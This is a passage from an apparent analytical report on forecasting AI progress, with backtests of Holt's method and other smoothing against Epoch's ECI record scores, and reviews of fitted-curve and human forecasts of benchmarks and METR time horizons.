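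Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, build on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translated into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They then estimated when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. A simple extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. A model in which automation keeps raising the pace gave February 2027 when they matched it to the 1.7 figure. The date was later when the model also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the May figure implies that AI's effect on progress is growing more slowly.

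Forecasters who use a causal model can still notice a trend break too late. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

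Mowshowitz grants that the scores of the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says they are not once the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast matched the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay also lists faster hiring as a possible cause and notes that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are very wide.

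These readings differ enough to affect a forecast. If the old pace was 15 points a year on Anthropic's scale, doubling it adds 15 points to a year's growth, while multiplying it by 1.63 adds about 9. The second reading also treats the gain from Mythos as a one-time increase in the level, so that gain does not grow with the forecast horizon.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions whether benchmark growth reflects progress in real work at all. Naam compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

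That growth gap is the more serious problem for the causal argument, because AI speeds up research only to the extent that it can do real research tasks. The gap does not show that Anthropic's progress did not accelerate, since Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. Faster progress at one leading developer would also be enough to change the slope of a frontier series.

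## Exponential smoothing tested on AI scores

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested exponential smoothing on the scores of AI models. Each of their series tracks one model on progressively newer questions, whereas a frontier series tracks progressively newer models. Their results show how smoothing performs on noisy test scores, but not whether it can forecast progress from one model to the next. A backtest on the ECI records gives some evidence on that.

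### The same models on newer questions

Thomas and colleagues collected 12 datasets in which every question has a date. In one, models classify US patents, each dated by when it was granted. Others draw on medical abstracts, news articles, court decisions and reports of software flaws. The team tested 13 open-weight models, then six of these again with reasoning switched on, making 19 versions in all. They grouped the questions by year or month to get a series of scores for each version, such as its accuracy on patents from 2006, from 2007 and so on.

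Scores in these series can rise or fall because the texts change while the model stays the same. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, tested separately, did better on questions about more recent news articles but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers.

Each forecast covered the next period and used only data from earlier ones. The team required at least five years or 12 months of unbroken history. It also used published results for 28 models to run the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

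| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Simple smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

(Chronos-2 is a neural network that its developers trained in advance to forecast time series. Two datasets lacked good enough dates for the monthly test.)

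On the monthly series, simple smoothing had a 21% smaller error than persistence, and every other method that models the series over time also beat persistence. On the yearly series and on LiveCodeBench, persistence beat all the classical methods. Only Chronos-2 beat persistence on the yearly series, by 3%.

### How much of this noise explains

A monthly score is based on about a twelfth as many questions as a yearly one, so it is noisier. The table below gives standard errors estimated from the number of questions. These are upper limits, calculated for a model that scores 50%.

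| Dataset | Questions per year | Questions per month | Standard error, yearly | Standard error, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (StreamingQA) | 1,200 | 110 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Scientific citations (SCIDOCA) | 5,000 | 400 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Patents (USPTO) | 10,000 | 830 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| arXiv papers (WildTime) | 129,000 | 10,100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With 830 patents a month, even a forecaster who knew a model's true accuracy would miss its next score by up to 1.4 points on average. Simple smoothing had about the same average error over all ten datasets, so a better method probably could not have reduced the error much.

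As a rough estimate from the local level model, a 21% gain over persistence means that q is about 0.07, so the typical real change in a month is about a quarter of the noise. A yearly score averages the noise over 12 times as many questions, and more real change builds up over a year than over a month. Together, these two effects raise q about a hundredfold, to roughly 7. The best smoothing weight is then almost 0.9, and smoothing can improve on persistence by only about 1%. When software estimates the weight from as few as five yearly scores, the error from a poor estimate can easily exceed that gain.

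This explanation does not hold for LiveCodeBench. The benchmark has about 44 problems a month, which gives a standard error of up to 7.5 points, so smoothing should have helped more there than on most of the other datasets. One reason it did not may be that the scores also changed a lot over time, and simple smoothing lags behind large changes. When Thomas and colleagues counted each family of models once, a month's score differed from the previous month's by 8.2 points on average, and from the score a year earlier by 18.7.

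Chance is another possible reason. The LiveCodeBench test covers only 12 target months, and all 28 models faced the same problems in each, so one unusually hard month affects every series. The linear trend was only 0.03 points behind persistence, which is far too little to rank the two. Extra noise did hurt persistence. When the team cut every month to 32 problems and left out the final month, which had only 12, persistence's advantage over the average of all past scores fell from 45% to 37%.

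On the monthly series, persistence had a 20% smaller error than the average of all past scores. But most of that gain came from errors that all 19 versions shared, and without them the gain was only 3%. Persistence was also worse than the average at picking which model would do best the following month. Shared errors affect forecasts of the best score but not of which developer will have it.

The monthly results are good evidence that smoothing works when noise is larger than real change and the level drifts in no consistent direction. Frontier scores rise steeply, and simple smoothing cannot beat persistence on a series like that. A test on frontier scores therefore needs a method that estimates the slope.

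### A backtest on the ECI records

The following backtest, calculated for this reference, applies Holt's method to the ECI record at the end of each quarter, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The record was 126.19 in all four quarters of 2023, so the method starts with a level of 126.19 and a trend of zero. The smoothing weights are α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

| Quarter | Record | Forecast | Error | New level | New trend | Persistence error |
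|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 126.51 | 126.19 | 0.32 | 126.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Q2 2024 | 130.00 | 126.40 | 3.60 | 128.20 | 0.59 | 3.49 |
| Q3 2024 | 136.64 | 128.79 | 7.85 | 132.71 | 1.77 | 6.64 |
| Q4 2024 | 142.67 | 134.48 | 8.19 | 138.57 | 2.99 | 6.03 |
| Q1 2025 | 144.63 | 141.57 | 3.06 | 143.10 | 3.45 | 1.96 |
| Q2 2025 | 147.51 | 146.55 | 0.96 | 147.03 | 3.60 | 2.88 |
| Q3 2025 | 150.00 | 150.63 | −0.63 | 150.31 | 3.50 | 2.49 |
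| Q4 2025 | 155.07 | 153.82 | 1.25 | 154.44 | 3.69 | 5.07 |
| Q1 2026 | 158.55 | 158.13 | 0.42 | 158.34 | 3.75 | 3.48 |
| Q2 2026 | 162.48 | 162.10 | 0.38 | 162.29 | 3.81 | 3.93 |

For the third quarter of 2024, for example, the forecast is the old level plus the old trend, 128.20 + 0.59 = 128.79. The actual record was 136.64, so the error was 7.85. Adding half the error to the forecast gives the new level, 128.79 + 3.93, or about 132.71. The trend rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 times the error, from 0.59 to 1.77.

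Holt's method was less accurate than persistence from Q2 2024 to Q1 2025, when progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, with a mean absolute error of 5.7 points against 4.5. From Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 it was more accurate, with an error of 0.7 points against 3.6.

Holt's method did worse than persistence in the first period because it smoothed the level. After Q3 2024 its level was 3.9 points below the record, and its trend added back only 1.8. Its forecast for the next quarter was therefore 2.1 points below the record that OpenAI's o1-mini had already set, whereas persistence started from that record. By the spring of 2025 the trend had reached 3.5 points a quarter, close to the actual pace, and it has stayed near that value since.

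### How far to trust the 0.7-point error

The second period contains only five forecasts, and their errors were smaller than the method should produce on average. If each score scatters around a steady trend by 1.2 points, as the ECI records do, and the scatter is independent, Holt's one-quarter forecasts should have a typical error of 1.2 × √1.61 = 1.5 points. (The 1 under the root comes from noise in the next score, and the 0.61 from earlier noise in the estimated level and trend.) That corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 1.2 points, compared with the 0.7 observed.

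The choice of dates also helped. The same records give different series if the quarters end one or two months earlier than calendar quarters. The next table repeats the calculation for all three sets of quarters. In each, the first period is the four quarters up to spring 2025 and the second is the next five.

| Quarters end in | Holt, first period | Persistence, first period | Holt, second period | Persistence, second period |
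|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, June, September, December | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| February, May, August, November | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| January, April, July, October | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

In every case, persistence is more accurate in the first period and Holt's method in the second. But Holt's error in the second period is about twice as large on the other two calendars. Those calendars also include the summer of 2026, when no model beat Claude Fable 5 before September. Holt's method forecast 165.2 for the end of August, 2.7 points above the record, which was still 162.48. Persistence forecast 161.71, which was 0.8 points too low.

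In the second period, the error was roughly 0.7 to 1.5 points, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for persistence. The three calendars use the same models, so they aren't three independent tests. All three depend on one change of pace followed by one stretch of steady growth.

### Damping and other weights

Damping would have made these forecasts worse. The next table uses the same α and β and the calendar quarters.

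| Method | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | Forecast for Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4.5 | 3.6 | 162.5 |
| Simple smoothing | 7.4 | 7.0 | 158.7 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 162.7 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 164.1 |
| Holt | 5.7 | 0.7 | 166.1 |

Damping reduces the forecast growth each quarter and keeps the estimated trend low. With φ = 0.9, the trend never rises much above 3.1 points a quarter, and the forecast uses only nine-tenths of it. All nine damped forecasts from Q2 2024 onwards were too low. Simple smoothing did far worse, as expected on a rising series, and its forecast for Q3 2026 is impossible because it is below the existing record of 162.48.

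These results are consistent with the forecasting competitions, in which damping usually helped. Damping helps when trends end or reverse, and growth in the ECI has done neither since 2024. If the frontier had stalled in mid-2025, the damped methods would probably have outperformed the undamped ones.

The smoothing weights matter as much as the choice of method. The weights of 0.5 and 0.3 are round numbers picked by hand after the whole series was known. The table shows the results other weights would have given.

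| Level weight α | Trend weight β | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | Forecast for Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 163.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 163.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 166.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 165.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 166.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 166.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 166.3 |

A forecaster who expected a noisy series might have chosen β = 0.1 or α = 0.2. With either value, Holt's method forecasts less accurately than persistence in both periods because it adjusts too slowly to the faster pace.

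The best results come from α = 1, which doesn't smooth the level. The forecast is then the latest record plus a smoothed trend, and it beats persistence even while the pace is changing. So on this series, smoothing helps estimate the slope but not the level. Averaging the level with older records removes some noise, but the series rises by 3.5 points a quarter and scatters by about 1.2, so the lag adds more error than the noise does.

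A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have learned this from the data. The record had not changed for four quarters, so with a starting trend of zero every pair of weights fitted the past perfectly, and software would have had no basis for choosing among them. By mid-2026 a large α clearly fits the data better, but only because the data now include the jump that the weights were supposed to handle.

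A much simpler rule, which adds the average quarterly rise over the past year to the latest record, does nearly as well. For Q2 2026, it gives 158.55 + (158.55 − 144.63) / 4 = 162.03, and the actual record was 162.48. The rule's mean absolute error is 3.7 points in the first period and 1.2 in the second. Over all nine quarters it averages 2.3 points, compared with 2.9 for Holt's method with the original weights, 1.9 with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and 4.0 for persistence. Most of the gain over persistence therefore comes from adding recent growth in some form, and the exponential weights contribute little.

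### Restarting after the first reasoning models

A forecaster in late September 2024 might have recognised reasoning models as a new kind of system and restarted the method. The obvious way to restart it is to set the level to the new record, 136.64, and the trend to the latest quarterly rise, 6.64 points.

The first forecast after the restart is 143.28 for Q4 2024, only 0.61 points above the actual record of 142.67. The next three are too high by 4.9, 5.4 and 5.2 points, because much of the rise in Q3 2024 was a one-time jump and the method treats the whole rise as lasting growth. Over the five quarters to the end of 2025, the restarted method has a mean absolute error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for Holt's method without a restart and 3.7 for persistence.

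The forecaster therefore needed to know both that something had changed and how much of the jump would continue, and one quarter of data could not show the latter. Restarting only the level and keeping the old, low trend, which is roughly what α = 1 does, would have avoided the overshoot.

### Forecasts a year ahead

The changing pace has a much larger effect on forecasts made a year ahead. The table gives the errors of forecasts made four quarters ahead, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and, for the damped trend, φ = 0.9. All the forecasts were too low.

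| Forecast made after | Target quarter | Record | Holt error | Damped error | Persistence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | Q1 2025 | 144.63 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Q2 2024 | Q2 2025 | 147.51 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | 150.00 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 | 155.07 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | 158.55 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.9 |
| Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | 162.48 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 15.0 |

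Holt's method has a mean error of 8.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the damped trend and 15.0 for persistence. None of its individual forecasts had an error close to that average. Those made in early 2024 missed by more than 14 points, which is a year's growth at the present pace, and those made in 2025 missed by about 1.4 points.

Holt's method never does worse than persistence here, unlike in the one-quarter test. Over four quarters, even a trend that is much too low adds enough growth to make up for the lag in the level. But the six forecasts overlap, so they contain much less information than six separate tests would.

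### The forecast for the third quarter of 2026

The data of 1 September allow one forecast for an unfinished quarter, Q3 2026. After Q2 the level is 162.29 and the trend is 3.81, so Holt's method forecasts a record of 166.1 at the end of September. Epoch AI's straight line through the records since September 2024 gives nearly the same figure, 166.3.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Franzen reported. Lee gave its score as 166, almost exactly the forecast. However, Mantell and Stewart put Astra's score at 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5, in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Against that figure, the forecast was 2.9 points too low, while a persistence forecast was 6.5 points too low.

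Lee's figure is probably the fairer comparison, because it is closer to the version of the index used for the forecast. Claude Fable 5.1's score also rose between the two reports, from 164 to 166. Some of Astra's three extra points may therefore reflect a shift at the top of the scale, which would also have raised a forecast recalculated from the later data. Holt's method beat persistence on either figure, but the size of its error depends on which figure counts as the outcome.

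The forecast's starting point has the same problem. When Claude Fable 5 set its record in June, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In the September data, their scores are 162.48 and 161.71. Replacing 162.48 with 161 in the last step of the backtest, with everything else unchanged, lowers the Q3 forecast from 166.1 to 165.1. Revisions can also lower scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an earlier version of the index, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, nearly a point above its September 2026 score.

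These revisions are at least as large as the errors in the second period of the backtest. A forecaster working in real time would have started from less settled scores and would probably have missed by more than 0.7 points on average, even with the same method and weights.

The forecast interval for Q3 depends heavily on which past errors the forecaster uses. The last five one-quarter errors have a typical size of 0.8 points. If errors are normally distributed, that gives a 90% interval from 164.8 to 167.4, which contains Lee's 166 but not the later 169. All nine errors since Q2 2024 have a typical size of 4.1 points, which widens the interval to between 159.3 and 172.9. This interval contains both figures, but values below 162.48 are impossible because the record had already reached that score.

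The narrow interval assumes that the pace will not change again, and the wide one assumes that changes like the one in 2024 are common. Epoch AI's interval for a new record on 24 September, from 162.7 to 171.8, is closer to the wide one. The nine errors include only one change of pace, so they cannot show how often such changes happen.

### The fourth quarter so far

The next forecast also looks too low. If the Q3 record is 169, Holt's method raises its trend to 4.2 points a quarter and forecasts 171.8 for the end of December. If the record is 166, it forecasts 169.8. Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 174 on 9 November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and the record can still rise before the quarter ends.

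Part of that gap could again come from the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes November's change of method, which moved scores by about a point on average. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a further problem. A perfect score would imply unlimited capability, so the calculation has to clip it to a slightly lower number. The choice of that number probably matters most for the strongest models, which set the records, because they have the most perfect scores.

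A shift of one point would still leave Fable 5.2 more than a point above the higher forecast. An error of that size is normal for a series with this much scatter.

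## How fitted curves and human forecasters have done

Most published forecasts of AI benchmark scores come from curves fitted to many models at once or from human judgement. Both methods have track records for 2025 and 2026, but these seldom cover the same series and dates as tests of smoothing.

### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Two of them fit an S-curve that leads straight to the score from a model's release date or from the computing power that went into its training. The other four take two steps. A straight line gives the best model's general capability at a given date (or amount of computing power), and an S-curve then turns capability into a benchmark score:

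capability = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × capability)))

The second formula has the same shape as the one behind the ECI. The team tried two measures of capability, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 is the weighted mix of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

Suppose the best Elo rating is 1,300 and rises by 100 points a year, while the S-curve crosses 50% at a rating of 1,350 and has d = 0.01. The forecast score is 38% today, 62% in a year and 82% in two years.

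Forecasting scores by way of capability helps most when a benchmark is new. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in August 2024, so a quarterly smoothing method would have had only two values by the end of that year. The two-step method can fit its line to record-setting models released before the benchmark existed, and it fits its S-curve to every model that has taken the test, including those that never set a record.

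For the backtest, the team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second group's scores on six benchmarks, then fitted it to the first two groups and forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models in percentage points. (This is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does.)

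| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicts PC-1 from the release date, then predicts the benchmark score from PC-1. For their actual forecasts, the researchers chose the second-best method, which uses Elo instead of PC-1, because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating. The backtest does not include a persistence baseline, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

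### Curves and people on the same benchmarks

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks. Their low forecasts assume simple software around the model, and their high ones assume the best software anyone has built for the test. Around the same time, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI later reviewed their answers, and its results also provide a check on the fitted curves.

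| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Curve, low | Curve, high | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
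| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

(The second figures in the first column include OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced in December 2024. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of human experts.)

The high curve and the survey made similar errors. The high curve was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, while the survey was 7 points too high and 20 points too low. A persistence forecast that already included o3 would have been 9 points too low on SWE-bench Verified and 47 points too low on Cybench. Across the four percentage benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 10 points for the survey and 30 for persistence.

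On Cybench, few of the respondents who explained their answers had extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. Ignoring the trend explains part of the survey's miss, but the fitted curve did extrapolate a trend and was still 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because almost all the models in their data predated the reasoning approach. A change in the pace of progress is a more likely cause of both misses, although one benchmark is not enough to settle it.

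The curve's RE-Bench forecast was also far too low, but that comparison is less fair. The forecast was based on scores from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best out of the models, and the final score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The researchers expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside that interval, but the interval was too wide to be much use for making decisions.

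No single growth rate would have worked for all five benchmarks. Cybench and OSWorld each rose by 2.1 in log-odds during 2025, FrontierMath by 0.8 and SWE-bench Verified by 0.5, starting from the scores that include o3. Forecasters had little history from which to estimate a separate rate for each benchmark. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release.

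Forecasters treated some of that surprising jump as faster growth, as Holt's method does. The median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exact, partly because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high.

The survey respondents' ranges were more reliable than their reasoning about Cybench. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Only about a third of respondents gave a valid range, and all of them were forecasting the same five outcomes, so the 684 ranges are weaker evidence of good calibration than that many would normally be.

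### A straight line from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested how well a straight line fitted to the record capability scores at the start of September 2024 would have forecast the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, which they attribute to reasoning models. They chose that date as close to the worst possible one for the forecast, because the first reasoning models appeared days later.

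That slight error contrasts with the ECI backtest, where Holt's forecasts from mid-2024 missed by 17 points a year later. The errors may differ because the forecasts use different amounts of history. The backtest began with GPT-4 and a slope of zero. Ho and colleagues estimated growth before April 2024 at 0.352 units a year on their own scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, which makes the estimate about 8.4 ECI points a year. The ECI rose far more slowly than that between GPT-4 and early 2024, so the higher rate probably reflects progress before GPT-4.

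Adding 8.4 points to the record of June 2024 gives 138.4 for June 2025, 9.1 points below the actual record. Starting from the September 2024 record, the same rule would have been 5.0 points too low a year later, compared with 10.2 for Holt's method. A better starting slope would thus have halved the errors, though it would not have removed the break. (Both calculations use capability scores that later tests helped to estimate.)

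The paper also tested whether a program could detect such breaks automatically. The program fits two joined lines and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace never changed, and detection took about four times as long with eight times as much noise. On the real data, the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of the threshold. A forecaster who relied on this rule to decide when to restart a smoothing method would have missed the 2024 break, even with data from late 2025.

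### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

Simple trend rules were available in January. The rules in the next table start from the 4.8-hour horizon that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The last rule assumes growth continues at the rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (50 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (289 minutes).

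| Rule | February 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every seven months | 6.2 hours | 18 hours |
| Horizon doubles every four months | 7.4 hours | 47 hours |
| Growth of the previous nine months continues | 7.8 hours | 63 hours |

The February estimate was above all three, but its 95% interval began at 5.3 hours, so it could not show which rule was right. Noise in the score could explain the whole surprise. Cotra's stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest tasks at least some of the time.

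The January forecast stayed close to the long-run trend, but either of the faster rules would have given a figure above Cotra's 80th percentile. It is not yet known whether the faster rules would have been more accurate, because METR's older tasks cannot reliably measure such long horizons. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer, so any year-end figure will come from a different test.

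The same January predictions included an ECI score of 169 for 2026. Holt's method, with the weights from the ECI backtest and data to the end of 2025, forecasts 154.44 + 4 × 3.69 = 169.2 for the end of 2026. Adding the previous year's rise to the latest record gives 167.5, and persistence gives 155.1. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by 9 November, so the January prediction and Holt's method were both already about five points too low. Holt's method had an advantage over the January prediction because it used scores that included Epoch AI's revisions through September 2026.

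The two January predictions do not fit together well. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the rate when Epoch AI launched the index, a rise from 155 to 169 would take the horizon from 4.8 hours to about 33, not the predicted 24. This simple check would have prompted a higher time-horizon forecast.

### Why Todd's forecasts were too low

The largest misses were on single benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, made for a panel Todd joined in August 2025. Todd had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that.

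Most forecasters did worse. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the public underestimated the results most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected METR's horizon at 80% success to be three hours at the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October.

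Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge given weak evidence, but the faster growth continued. Todd had also thought of progress in percentage points. In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as going from 10% to 12%. Forecasts that add two points a year at the bottom of an S-curve will therefore be far too low.

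A change in the test made the FrontierMath miss look larger than it was. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, so the 94% almost certainly comes from the new version. If 43% of the old questions were faulty and no model got credit for them, 94% on the new test corresponds to about 54% on the old one. Todd's forecast of 32% would then be 22 points too low instead of 62. It was still a clear miss, since scores on the old test had passed 32% a year early.

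A forecaster at the end of 2025 who assumed log-odds would keep growing at that year's rate would have predicted 55% for September 2026 on the old test, close to 54%. Some of that closeness is luck, because the calculation starts from OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3. Starting from Epoch AI's own 18.7% gives 61%, more than the faulty questions allowed. Comparing this result with Todd's forecast is also unfair, because Todd made it several months earlier.

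Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes very rapid progress from 2025 onwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Always raising people's forecasts would have made these less accurate.

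All these records cover the same short period, when progress ran faster than the older trend, so ten forecasters who were too low are not ten independent tests. No one has compared smoothing, fitted curves and human judgement on the same frontier series, from the same dates, using only the scores published at the time. The January ECI forecast comes closest, but it is a single number. The new benchmarks in the 2025 survey had almost no earlier scores, so a fair comparison with smoothing was impossible.

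### Scores and real work

Accurate score forecasts may still be a poor guide to what AI can do at work. Naam found that horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal estimates and 41 times Google's for the same models. The gap is wider for the frontier as a whole. On 1 September 2026, the ECI implied a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

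Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR's findings support this. Kwa and colleagues found much lower performance on less structured tasks, and later work by METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored by an algorithm. Performance also varies greatly with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

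A trend forecast can still be useful when the ratio is large. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of growth at one doubling every four months. If real work always lagged the benchmarks by 20 months, a forecaster could add 20 months to the forecast dates. But the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon since June suggests that the lag may be lengthening.

Part of the gap probably comes from the 80% threshold. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, at least ten times the 12-minute horizon at 80%. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon was only about five times the 80% one. Tasks that nobody could complete as described would raise this ratio. If they make up 15% of what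 researchers delegate, agents must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

The growth comparison also depends on what researchers delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If, as models improve, researchers give them harder tasks of the same length, the internal horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability. A benchmark's tasks stay fixed, so its trend is easier to interpret but less representative of real work.

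The best reply to Naam is an experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The group with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Progress between the two models therefore helped people with a real engineering task as well as raising test scores.

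This answers only part of the objection. The study was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is the kind of result a computer can measure. It also tested people working with AI, whereas Naam's horizons concern tasks that AI completes alone. It offers no evidence on choosing a research direction or judging whether a result matters.

Forecasts of practical effects have had a more mixed record than forecasts of scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey, whose median was close on most benchmarks, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of that year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They underestimated the practical effect, which is the opposite of Naam's concern.

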